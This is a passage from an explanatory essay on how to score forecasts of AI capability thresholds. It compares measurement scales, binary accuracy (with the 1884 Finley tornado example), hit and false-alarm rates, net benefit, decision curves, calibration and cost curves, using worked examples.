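The size of a forecast's error depends on the scale, so the forecast closest to the result on one scale can be further away than a rival on another. Test scores can be expressed as percentages or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. Task lengths can be compared in hours or in doublings.

| Result | Forecast A | Forecast B | Smaller error in ordinary units | Smaller error on the other scale |
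|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on a test | 88% | 99% | B (4 points against 7) | A (0.95 against 1.65 in log-odds) |
| Tasks of 12 hours | 4 hours | 22 hours | A (8 hours against 10) | B (0.9 doublings against 1.6) |

In the first row, the model fails 5 tasks in 100. Forecast A implied 12 failures, 2.4 times the actual number, while B implied 1, a fifth of the actual number. Log-odds measure those ratios. In the second row, A was too low by a factor of three and B too high by a factor of less than two.

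For preparation, the most useful scale is one on which progress is steady, because equal errors in level are then equal errors in date. This favours log-odds for test scores and doublings for task lengths. In Ho and colleagues' fitted equation, the log-odds of a score rise in proportion to capability, so a model needs about as much extra capability to go from 95% to 98% as from 50% to 73%. Forecasters already seem to think in ratios. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Both of those figures differ from the median by a factor of about 1.6. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest time horizon was already 16 hours above her median in November.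 That is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at the November rate.

Doublings of a task's length do not all add quite the same difficulty for AI, though METR's original method assumes they do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results more accurately under a set of proper scoring rules. If a model's true horizon was 30 minutes, a forecast of 3 minutes was further off in doublings than a forecast of 2 hours, but may have been closer in difficulty.

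The size of a forecast's error depends on the scale the scorer uses, though not on the committee's threshold. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that, for scores built like the CRPS, changing the scale has the same effect as changing how much weight each level receives. Measuring hours in doublings, for example, gives the stretch from 1 to 2 hours as much weight as the stretch from 10 to 20. A threshold-weighted CRPS makes these weights explicit. Scorers who use the ordinary CRPS also choose weights when they pick a scale, so they should announce the scale before the results are in. Whether a forecast fell on the right side of a capability threshold doesn't depend on the scale, because 62 is above 60 on any scale that keeps scores in order.

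### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. Errors in percentage points then shrink whether or not anyone is forecasting well. If the best model scores 98%, forecasts of 97% and 99% both miss by only one point, and a far stronger model might also have scored 98%. Similarly, while every model scores close to zero on a very hard test, a forecaster can keep a tiny average error by predicting zero each time, until scores start to climb.

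Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can measure them only with the tasks it has. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was so wide, the newsletter Understanding AI explained, because METR needs tasks that a model cannot do to establish an upper limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once, according to Cotra. The data fit a true value of 12 hours, which would make a forecast of 8 hours much more accurate than one of 50, but they also fit a true value of 60, which would reverse that ranking. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,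 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

The measure relies on how long people take to complete the tasks, and those times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is 1.2 doublings, more than the gap between Cotra's median and a working week. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore easier to score reliably than a forecast of the level, although a capability threshold is usually a level.

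Forecasters discount a test that they expect models to saturate. In a pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 10 superforecasters gave a median chance of 8% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Their median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. They would have learned little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, because many already expected models to master it by 2027. A small error in forecasting scores on such a test is weak evidence that someone can forecast the abilities that matter.

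A composite index can add harder tests as the old ones saturate, but it averages over different skills. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A forecast could match the overall index exactly and still be off by several points on the skill a capability threshold covers.

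## Judging a forecast by whether it fell on the right side of the line

Binary accuracy is the share of forecasts that fell on the same side of the threshold as the outcome. If the threshold is 60 and the model scores 62, a forecast of 75 counts as right and a forecast of 58 counts as wrong, even though 58 is closer to the actual score.

For a forecast of a test score, the line is the capability threshold. For a probability of crossing that threshold, scorers usually count anything above 50% as a "yes" and anything else as a "no". Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecast was correct. *Hindcast* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models forecast the outcomes of past prediction markets, uses this rule and reports accuracy beside the Brier score. The median forecast that OpenAI would raise its CBRN rating in 2025 was 30%, which counts as a "no", and it was wrong because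 OpenAI did raise the rating.

### Two forecasters, twenty questions

Suppose two people forecast the same 20 questions about crossings, and a crossing occurs in 4 of them.

| | Probabilities given to the 4 crossings | Probabilities given to the 16 non-crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% for five, 2% for eleven |
| Forecaster B | 70%, 70%, 70%, 2% | 70% for one, 2% for fifteen |

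A is cautious and rarely commits to a "yes". B is bolder and usually right, but gave one of the crossings almost no chance. A 50% cut turns their probabilities into these calls, shown with those of someone who says "no" every time:

| | Correct alarms | Misses | False alarms | Correct quiet | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 17/20 = 85% |
| Forecaster B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 18/20 = 90% |
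| Always "no" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16/20 = 80% |

B wins by one question, and A beats the person who always says "no" by one question.

### Hit rates and false alarms

Accuracy adds up two kinds of success and hides which kind of error a forecaster makes. Three other rates, all from the same four counts, show the errors separately:

| Rate | How to compute it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Correct alarms ÷ all crossings | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
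| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ all non-crossings | 0/16 = 0% | 1/16 ≈ 6% |
| False-alarm ratio | False alarms ÷ all alarms | 0/1 = 0% | 1/4 = 25% |

OpenAI's framework calls the hit rate "recall", and the false-alarm ratio is one minus what it calls "precision". A company that has just heard an alarm cares about the false-alarm ratio, because it gives the chance that the alarm is wrong. The false-alarm rate is how often a forecaster raises an alarm when no crossing is coming.

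Even specialists confuse the last two names. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals and found that 10 of the 26 that used these terms did not follow the accepted definitions. A US government page, *Hazards Assessment Verification for Heavy Precipitation* (2008), labels the formula for the ratio "false alarm rate" and the formula for accuracy "hit rate". Forecaster B's "false alarm rate" could therefore be 6% or 25%, so anyone who publishes such a rate should also publish the four counts.

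None of these rates is a safe target by itself, because a forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by answering "yes" to all 20 questions, or a false-alarm rate of zero by answering "no" to all of them.

### Why people count right and wrong calls

A company often faces a yes-or-no decision about whether to apply stronger safeguards, and a forecast that led to the wrong choice did not help, however close it came. Accuracy is also easy to calculate, as the number of correct forecasts divided by the total. Anyone with the list of forecasts and outcomes can repeat the count, and a regulator or a journalist can explain the result in one sentence. Accuracy can even be used to score forecasters who give no probabilities and only state whether the next model will cross the threshold.

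Accuracy also penalizes extreme errors less than the log score does. If a forecaster gives a 0% chance to a crossing that occurs, the log score imposes an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset, while accuracy counts it as one wrong answer out of 20.

These attractions may help explain why accuracy is so common in machine learning. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and find out how researchers evaluate binary classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two groups. Among the papers with such classifiers, accuracy appeared in about 56% at ICML, a large general machine learning conference, 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, and 34% at CHIL, which covers machine learning in health. Proper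 scoring rules such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML. A second, stronger model gave similar results, and the team checked a few papers by hand. Few of the papers would have concerned forecasts of AI capabilities, so the results describe practice in machine learning generally.

The health researchers preferred AUC-ROC, which appeared in 79% of the CHIL papers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A scores higher than B on this measure, 0.88 to 0.84, because A gave every crossing at least as high a probability as any non-crossing, while B gave one crossing its lowest probability.

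### Saying "no" to rare events

The best-known warning about accuracy is over 140 years old. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results for 2,803 forecasts:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
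| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that they rested on a "serious fallacy". Tornadoes were so rare that a person who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet that person would have missed all 51 tornadoes, including the 28 that Finley caught.

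Finley could even have raised his accuracy by discarding some of his tornado forecasts at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines him tossing a coin before each tornado forecast and issuing it only if the coin came up heads. He would have correctly forecast about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but with only about 37 false alarms instead of 72, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

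If only 1 question in 50 ends in a crossing, a forecaster who always says "no" is right 98% of the time but never warns of a crossing. An accuracy of 85% therefore means little without the base rate. It is poor when 2% of the questions end in a crossing, modest when 20% do, and good when half do.

Scorers can allow for the base rate with a skill score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this as the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible improvement. With "always no" as the reference, A made 1 of the 4 possible improvements, a skill of 25%, and B made 2, a skill of 50%. Finley's skill was −86%. The negative score makes the problem visible but does not solve it. A skill score of this kind gives people who answered the same questions the same ranking as accuracy does, so Finley still comes out behind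 someone who never forecast a tornado.

### From 1% to 49%

Accuracy at a 50% cut treats a forecast of 49% the same as a forecast of 1%. A gave 20% to three of the crossings and B gave 2% to one, and each of these forecasts counts as one miss. But a company that saw A's 20% had some reason to prepare, while B's 2% would have reassured almost anyone. Accuracy also ignores that A sorted the questions usefully. All four crossings were among the nine questions to which A gave 20% or more, and none was among the eleven to which A gave 2%.

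Two forecasters can have the same accuracy even when only one of them knows the risks. Suppose that ten models each have a 40% chance of crossing a threshold and ten others each have a 1% chance. One forecaster knows these probabilities and reports them, while another reports 0% for all twenty models. Both have made twenty "no" calls, so their accuracy will be the same whatever happens, although about four of the first ten models are likely to cross.

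On the other hand, moving one forecast from just below 50% to just above it changes the result by a full question, as Harrell (2017) points out in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*. With 20 questions, that is five percentage points, the whole gap between A and B. Harrell also simulated 400 people whose chance of some outcome depended on their age and sex, then fitted several statistical models to the data. The model that ignored sex had the highest accuracy, even though sex had a strong effect in the simulation, so a scorer who picked the model by accuracy would have discarded a real cause.

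Accuracy also gives forecasters no reason to state their honest probabilities. Someone who believes that a crossing has a 20% chance expects to be right 80% of the time whether they state 20%, 0%, 2% or 49%. Only a stated probability above 50% lowers their expected score. Accuracy is therefore a proper scoring rule, because no lie improves the expected score, but it is not strictly proper, because some lies don't lower it. The title of Harrell's post calls such scores improper, and *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) corrects this.

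Brehmer and Gneiting also show how accuracy is related to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. When that difference is the penalty, a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% can expect a lower penalty by reporting 0%. If the scorer first rounds every probability to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer, forecasters no longer gain by lying, because only the side of 50% a probability falls on affects the score. The average penalty is then the share of wrong calls.

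This is a serious weakness for a company with an action probability of 20%. If it paid its forecasters by accuracy, someone who believed 30% could report 5% without losing any pay, because both are below 50%, and the company would not act. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions, and recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

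### Equal costs

The 50% cut is right for a decision-maker who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the chance of a crossing is p, acting leads to a false alarm with probability 1 − p and waiting leads to a miss with probability p, so acting is better once p exceeds 50%. Accuracy also weights the two errors equally, since each counts as one wrong answer, so it is in effect net benefit at an action probability of 50%.

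The assumption that misses and false alarms are equally bad rarely suits a dangerous event. Stephenson notes that failing to forecast a tornado usually does more damage than forecasting one that never appears. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, says that missing fog at an airport can be so damaging that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often. Flores and colleagues note that a court that judged its sentencing tools by accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

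Suppose a company acts on any probability of 20% or more. B's calls stay the same, because B gave no probabilities between 20% and 50%. A now has 4 correct alarms, 5 false alarms and no misses, so A's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, below that of someone who always says "no". But if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, A's errors are as bad as 5 false alarms and B's are as bad as 11. This company should therefore rank A first, even though A has the lowest accuracy of the three.

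Finley's forecasts look better when judged the same way. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, he gained 28 correct alarms but added 72 false ones. If a warning could prevent the damage, his forecasts were worth having for anyone who considered a missed tornado at least 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

In November 1884, in one of the early replies to Finley, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Someone who always gives the same answer scores zero, and Finley scores 0.52. At a 50% cut, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.69. Peirce's measure removes the reward for always saying "no", but the base rate determines how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. With 4 crossings and 16 non-crossings, each miss lowers the score by a quarter of a point and each false alarm by a sixteenth, so a miss counts as much as four false alarms. In Finley's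 data it counts as much as 54, because tornadoes were rarer. The calculation doesn't include the harm that a tornado or a dangerous model could do. Peirce's paper also contained a formula for the average profit from each forecast, which Murphy thinks was quite possibly the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth in money.

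## Net benefit and decision curves

Accuracy suits a decision-maker who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the decision-maker thinks one error is worse, the scorer can convert that view into an action probability and use net benefit.

### Deriving the action probability

Let C be the harm of acting when no crossing comes, and L the harm of failing to act on a crossing. If the chance of a crossing is q, acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected harm is (1 − q)C. Waiting turns out to be a mistake with probability q, so its expected harm is qL. Acting is the better choice when (1 − q)C is less than qL, which is the same as:

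q > C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the action probability, p. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a company can find its action probability without estimating the absolute size of either.

Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = C/L, so the odds of the action probability equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Acting at 20% therefore means treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, imagine a doctor expressing this preference as "I would not do more than five biopsies to find one cancer." Four of the five biopsies would be needless. An AI company could similarly ask its safety staff how many models they would place under strict safeguards to catch one that needed them. An answer of ten implies an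 action probability of 10%.

### From storm warnings to biopsies

Meteorologists developed this reasoning for weather warnings. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces what is now called the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Glenn Brier, who devised the Brier score, used the model in a 1955 paper with J. C. Thompson. In the model, protection costs the same whether or not bad weather arrives, and bad weather without protection causes a loss.

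Suppose closing the harbour for a night costs $20,000 and a storm does $100,000 of damage if the harbour is open. When the chance of a storm is 30%, staying open has an expected cost of $30,000, so the harbourmaster should close. The two options have the same expected cost when the chance is 20%, which is the cost of closing divided by the damage from a storm.

Cost divided by loss equals C/(C + L) when L is the loss minus the cost of closing. The port pays $20,000 for closing even on a stormy night, so a miss that loses $100,000 leaves it only $80,000 worse off than a correct alarm. With C at $20,000 and L at $80,000, C/(C + L) is again 20%.

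In the model, protection prevents all of the damage. If closing the harbour prevented only half, a correct alarm would save $50,000 and cost $20,000, a gain of $30,000. The action probability would then be 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. By the same arithmetic, a company whose safeguards stop only some misuse should wait for a higher probability before paying for them, unless it can find better ones.

Richardson points out that the calculation also assumes that someone can express the consequences as numbers and that the decision-maker cares only about the average cost over many occasions. The second assumption is doubtful for a company that faces a handful of decisions, one of which could end in catastrophe. Richardson suggests replacing money with utility, a measure of how much the outcomes matter to the decision-maker. A company that dreads a catastrophe more than its monetary cost alone would justify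 would enter a larger L and get a lower action probability, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same.

The method reached its present form in medicine. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) objected that researchers usually judged medical prediction models by accuracy measures that ignored what happened to patients. Full decision analyses considered the consequences, but they were cumbersome and often required extra data. Vickers and Elkin wanted a method that needed only the predictions and the outcomes. They inferred how a patient weighs the two errors from the action probability, which is the risk at which that patient would choose treatment. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues describe decision curve analysis as the primary method for assessing whether a medical model is useful in practice.

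### The formula and its two baselines

Write TP for the number of correct alarms (true positives), FP for the number of false alarms (false positives) and n for the number of questions. Net benefit is then:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Peirce's profit formula of 1884 had the same form as net benefit. It multiplied the number of correct alarms by the profit from each, subtracted the number of false alarms multiplied by the loss from each, and divided the result by the number of forecasts. Net benefit sets the profit from a correct alarm at 1, which makes the loss from a false alarm p/(1 − p).

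These odds are an exchange rate between the two kinds of alarm. At an action probability of 10%, they are one to nine, so nine false alarms cancel one correct alarm. In the 20 questions from the previous section, a company that acted on every forecast of 10% or more would have got 4 correct alarms and 5 false ones from Forecaster A, the cautious one, and 3 correct alarms and 1 false one from Forecaster B:

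A: 4/20 − 5/20 × 1/9 = 0.172

B: 3/20 − 1/20 × 1/9 = 0.144

The formula has no term for misses, but each miss lowers the score by reducing the number of correct alarms.

A company could also ignore the forecasts and follow a fixed policy. If it never acts, it raises no alarms and its net benefit is 0. If it always acts, it raises 4 correct alarms and 16 false ones, and its net benefit is 4/20 − 16/20 × 1/9 = 0.111. Both A and B do better than either policy. The highest possible net benefit is 0.2, the base rate, which a company would get by raising a correct alarm for every crossing and no false alarms.

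The cost-loss model ranks forecasts in the same order but scores them in money. If a round of safeguards costs $10 million and a crossing without them does $100 million of damage, the action probability is again 10%.

| Policy | Rounds of safeguards | Crossings without safeguards | Average cost per question | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 4 | $20.0 million | 0 |
| Always act | 20 | 0 | $10.0 million | 0.111 |
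| Follow B | 4 | 1 | $7.0 million | 0.144 |
| Follow A | 9 | 0 | $4.5 million | 0.172 |
| Perfect forecasts | 4 | 0 | $2.0 million | 0.200 |

Net benefit is the saving per question compared with never acting, divided by the $90 million that each correct alarm saves. For A, the saving is $15.5 million per question, so the net benefit is 15.5/90, or 0.172.

Richardson measures the value of forecasts against a more demanding baseline. He compares them with the cheaper of the two fixed policies, which anyone who knows the base rate could follow, and expresses the saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save. Here the cheaper policy is to act every time, which costs $10 million per question. Perfect forecasts would save $8 million of that. A saves $5.5 million, or 69% of the possible saving, and B saves $3 million, or 38%. A's lead looks much larger on this scale than the gap between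 0.172 and 0.144.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the action probability. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue that many readers would find it easier with "preference" on the horizontal axis and "benefit" on the vertical one. These are some of the points on the curves for the 20 questions:

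| Action probability | A | B | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 0.129 | −0.143 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.100 | −0.600 | 0 |

The curves of A and B meet at an action probability of 20%. There, A gives one more correct alarm than B and four more false ones, and one correct alarm offsets exactly four false ones. Above 20%, A's many forecasts of 20% no longer lead to action, so A has only one correct alarm and B is better. The curve for always acting falls to zero at the base rate, which is also 20% here, and is negative above it.

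Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. If two curves cross within that range, it is hard to say which model is best, as Talluri and Shete (2016) note in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*. But sometimes there is no need to choose only one. Suppose a company starts testing an AI model at a 5% chance of crossing the capability threshold, starts building safeguards at 20% and halts development at 50%. It could use A to decide whether to test, B to decide whether to halt, and either one to decide whether to build safeguards, since the two are equally good at 20%.

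At 5%, B does worse than a company that always acts. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives two simple conditions that explain such results:

- Following a forecaster is better than never acting if the share of alarms that prove correct is above the action probability.
- Following a forecaster is better than always acting if, among the questions without an alarm, the share that end in a crossing is below the action probability.

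B gave no alarm on 16 questions, and one of them (6.25%) ended in a crossing. A company with an action probability of 5% should have acted on all 16, since a 6.25% risk was more than it would accept.

By the same conditions, Finley's tornado forecasts were better than both always acting and never acting for anyone with an action probability between 0.9% and 28%. Tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado and 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado (0.9%). Gilbert's criticism relied on accuracy, which corresponds to an action probability of 50%.

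A yes-or-no forecast is useful only to people whose action probability, the probability at which they would act, falls within a limited range. Richardson examined five-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) of whether at least a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A single run of the centre's weather model gave a yes-or-no forecast. People with action probabilities around 30% got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts from it, but those below 20% or above 60% got nothing. The centre also ran its model many times with slight variations to calculate a probability of rain. When users acted on that probability at their own cut-offs, all of them gained more than from the single run, and the forecasts were useful to a much wider range of people. An AI forecaster who says only whether the next model will cross a threshold has in effect chosen one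 action probability for everyone who uses the forecast.

### Accuracy and Peirce's score as special cases

At an action probability of 50%, the odds are one to one, so net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false alarms, divided by n. Accuracy is the number of correct alarms plus the number of correct quiet calls, divided by n. Since the correct quiet calls are all the non-crossings except the false alarms:

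accuracy = NB at 50% + share of questions without a crossing

In the 20 questions, that share is 0.80, so A's accuracy is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85, B's is 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90, and someone who always says "no" gets 0 + 0.80 = 0.80. The share is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so accuracy and net benefit at 50% always produce the same ranking. When events are rare, the share is close to 1, so accuracy can be high even if the forecasts are poor. In Finley's data, the share is 0.982 and his net benefit at 50% is −0.016, which add up to his accuracy of 96.6%.

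Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is another special case. If the action probability equals the base rate, net benefit is the base rate times Peirce's score. With a cut at 20%, A has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a score of 0.69 and a net benefit of 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.138, as in the table. Peirce's score therefore suits a decision-maker whose action probability equals the base rate, which would be 1.8% for Finley's tornadoes.

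### Which side of the action probability

At an action probability of 10%, a forecast of 11% has the same effect as a forecast of 99%, because the company acts on both. Suppose a forecaster believes a crossing has a 30% chance. Stating any probability of 10% or more gives an expected net benefit of 0.3 − 0.7 × 1/9 = 0.22, and stating a lower one gives 0. The forecaster can therefore exaggerate to 99% and expect the same net benefit as from stating 30%. Like accuracy, net benefit at a single action probability is thus proper but not strictly proper.

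If the company acts at 20% and pays its forecasters by net benefit at 20%, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 5% gives up an expected 0.3 − 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.125. Scoring by accuracy would not penalize that report. Misreporting is therefore less of a concern under net benefit, because it lowers a forecaster's expected pay exactly when it would change the company's decision.

Other users of the forecasts are not protected in this way. A regulator who acts at 50% would wrongly act on a forecast of 99% that should have been 30%. The scorer can reduce the problem by examining the whole decision curve, or by not announcing the action probability in advance, because exaggerating a forecast could then lower the forecaster's score at another point on the curve.

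Net benefit also jumps when a forecast moves past the action probability. B gave one of the four crossings a probability of 2%. If B had said 10%, B's net benefit at an action probability of 10% would have been 0.194, and B would have beaten A, so A's lead there depends on one forecast. Hoessly advises analysts to show this kind of uncertainty, for example by recalculating the curve on many random samples of the data. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) added confidence intervals to the method. With only four crossings, the intervals for A and B would be wide.

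### Badly calibrated forecasts

People who act on forecasts at a fixed action probability treat the forecast probabilities as correct. If they are wrong, following them can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose a third forecaster gives 60% to five of the 20 questions, only one of which ends in a crossing, and 2% to the other fifteen, three of which do. A company with an action probability of 50% would have 1 correct alarm and 4 false ones, for a net benefit of 1/20 − 4/20 = −0.15, compared with 0 for never acting. A company with an action probability of 10% would score 0.028, compared with 0.111 for always acting.

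Van Calster and Vickers investigated how this happens. They simulated 500,000 patients at a time, gave each an accurate risk, then distorted the risks and calculated the net benefit at many action probabilities. Every distortion reduced it, but only some made the predictions worse than a fixed policy:

| Distortion | Where the predictions could be worse than a fixed policy |
|---|---|
| Risks too high | Worse than never acting, at some action probabilities above the base rate |
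| Risks too low | Worse than always acting, at some action probabilities below the base rate |
| Risks too extreme | Both of the above |
| Risks too close to the base rate | Nowhere |

The same pattern appears in real data. A version of the Framingham risk score overestimated British patients' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which was about 7% for women and 9% for men. At action probabilities of around 20% and above, using the score was worse than treating nobody.

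In AI, the second distortion is more likely, since forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than occurred. If their probabilities of a crossing are too low for the same reason, the simulations suggest that companies with action probabilities below the base rate, which fear a miss most, are most at risk. They could end up worse off than if they had always prepared for a crossing without consulting a forecaster.

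Recalibration can repair much of the damage by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of events that followed such forecasts. The third forecaster's 60% and 2% would both become 20%, because one question in five ended in a crossing in each group. A company with an action probability of 10% would then always act, and one with 50% would never act. The recalibrated forecasts contain no information beyond the base rate, but they do no harm. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, prove that if events follow forecasts of each probability as often as stated, acting on the forecasts is never worse than a fixed policy. Hoessly stresses that this guarantee holds in expectation, so a short run of forecasts can still do worse by chance.

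Beating both fixed policies does not prove that forecasts are well calibrated. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues warn in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a model can pass that test and still lose a good deal of benefit to poor calibration. For example, A scores 0.050 at an action probability of 30%, better than either fixed policy. But three of the eight questions to which A gave 20% ended in a crossing, a rate of 37.5%. If A had said 37.5% for those questions, a company that acts at 30% would have acted on all eight, and A would have scored 0.093.

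To show this possible improvement, Millard and colleagues recommend plotting a second curve of the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the forecaster's numbers could achieve. The gap between the two curves is how much recalibration could add. For small sets of questions, the second curve tends to be too high because it uses the outcomes to choose the cut-offs. Even if A's 20% was exactly right, three or more crossings in eight questions would happen about one time in five.

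*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out that net benefit is especially sensitive to calibration errors close to the action probability. If a company acts at 10%, a forecast of 7% when the true chance is 13% leads to the wrong decision, but a forecast of 60% when the true chance is 90% does not change the decision.

### Dependence on the base rate

Suppose crossings become rarer and occur in 5% of questions instead of 20%, while the forecasters stay equally good at telling crossings from non-crossings. At an action probability of 10%, A still catches every crossing and raises a false alarm on 31% of the other questions. B still catches three-quarters of the crossings and raises a false alarm on 6% of the others. The ranking nevertheless changes:

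| Base rate | A | B | Always act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 5% | 0.017 | 0.031 | −0.056 |

When crossings are rarer, A's higher hit rate adds less net benefit, and there are more non-crossings that could cause false alarms. The two forecasters have equal net benefit when the base rate is 10%, the same as the action probability.

This makes net benefit a poor way to compare forecasters who answered different questions. A score of 0.10 is perfect on questions with a base rate of 10%, but only a fifth of the maximum on questions with a base rate of 50%. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by the base rate to show it as a share of the maximum, but this share still depends on the base rate. In the example, A's share falls from 86% to 34% and B's from 72% to 62%, so their order changes.

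For a company choosing which forecaster to follow, net benefit's dependence on the base rate is a reason to use it, since more false alarms do more harm. But past questions may have a different base rate from future ones. For instance, forecasting sites tend to ask about thresholds that seem within reach, while a company also has to decide about models that are probably nowhere near one. The company can record each forecaster's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, then recalculate net benefit for the base rate it expects, as in the table. This assumes that both rates stay the same, which is less likely if the new questions are much easier or harder.

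### Cost curves

Machine-learning researchers developed a similar graph, the cost curve, which shows the expected cost of errors instead of the benefit of correct alarms. Millard and colleagues compared decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve, which also uses the action probability as the cut-off. Its height at an action probability p is:

cost = 2 × [(1 − p) × misses/n + p × false alarms/n]

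At a 10% threshold, A has no misses and 5 false alarms, so its loss is 2 × 0.1 × 5/20 = 0.05. B has one miss and one false alarm, so its loss is 2 × (0.9 × 1/20 + 0.1 × 1/20) = 0.10. A has the lower loss and, as before, the higher net benefit.

Millard and colleagues prove that the two measures always agree in this way, because one can be calculated from the other:

NB = base rate − cost/(2(1 − p))

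The base rate is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, and 2(1 − p) is the same for everyone at a given action probability. The forecaster with the lowest cost therefore has the highest net benefit. Flores and colleagues prove the same relationship with the cost on a slightly different scale. A company with a single action probability will choose the same forecaster from either graph.

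However, net benefit and cost can differ on how the gap at one action probability compares with the gap at another. In net benefit, A leads by 0.028 at 10% and B leads by 0.050 at 50%, so B's advantage looks nearly twice as large. In cost, both leads are 0.05. The measures differ because net benefit gives a correct alarm the same value at every action probability, while the Brier curve keeps the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm constant. Millard and colleagues show with medical examples that neither assumption holds in general. Combining results from several action probabilities therefore requires first deciding how much a miss matters at each.

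## Scores that average over many action probabilities

A laboratory, a regulator and an insurer may read the same forecast but should act on it at different probabilities. Suppose the insurer raises premiums when the chance of a crossing reaches 5%, the laboratory starts building safeguards at 10%, and the regulator orders a halt at 50%. A decision curve shows how well Forecasters A and B would serve each of them, but a forecasting tournament that awards a prize needs one number for each forecaster.

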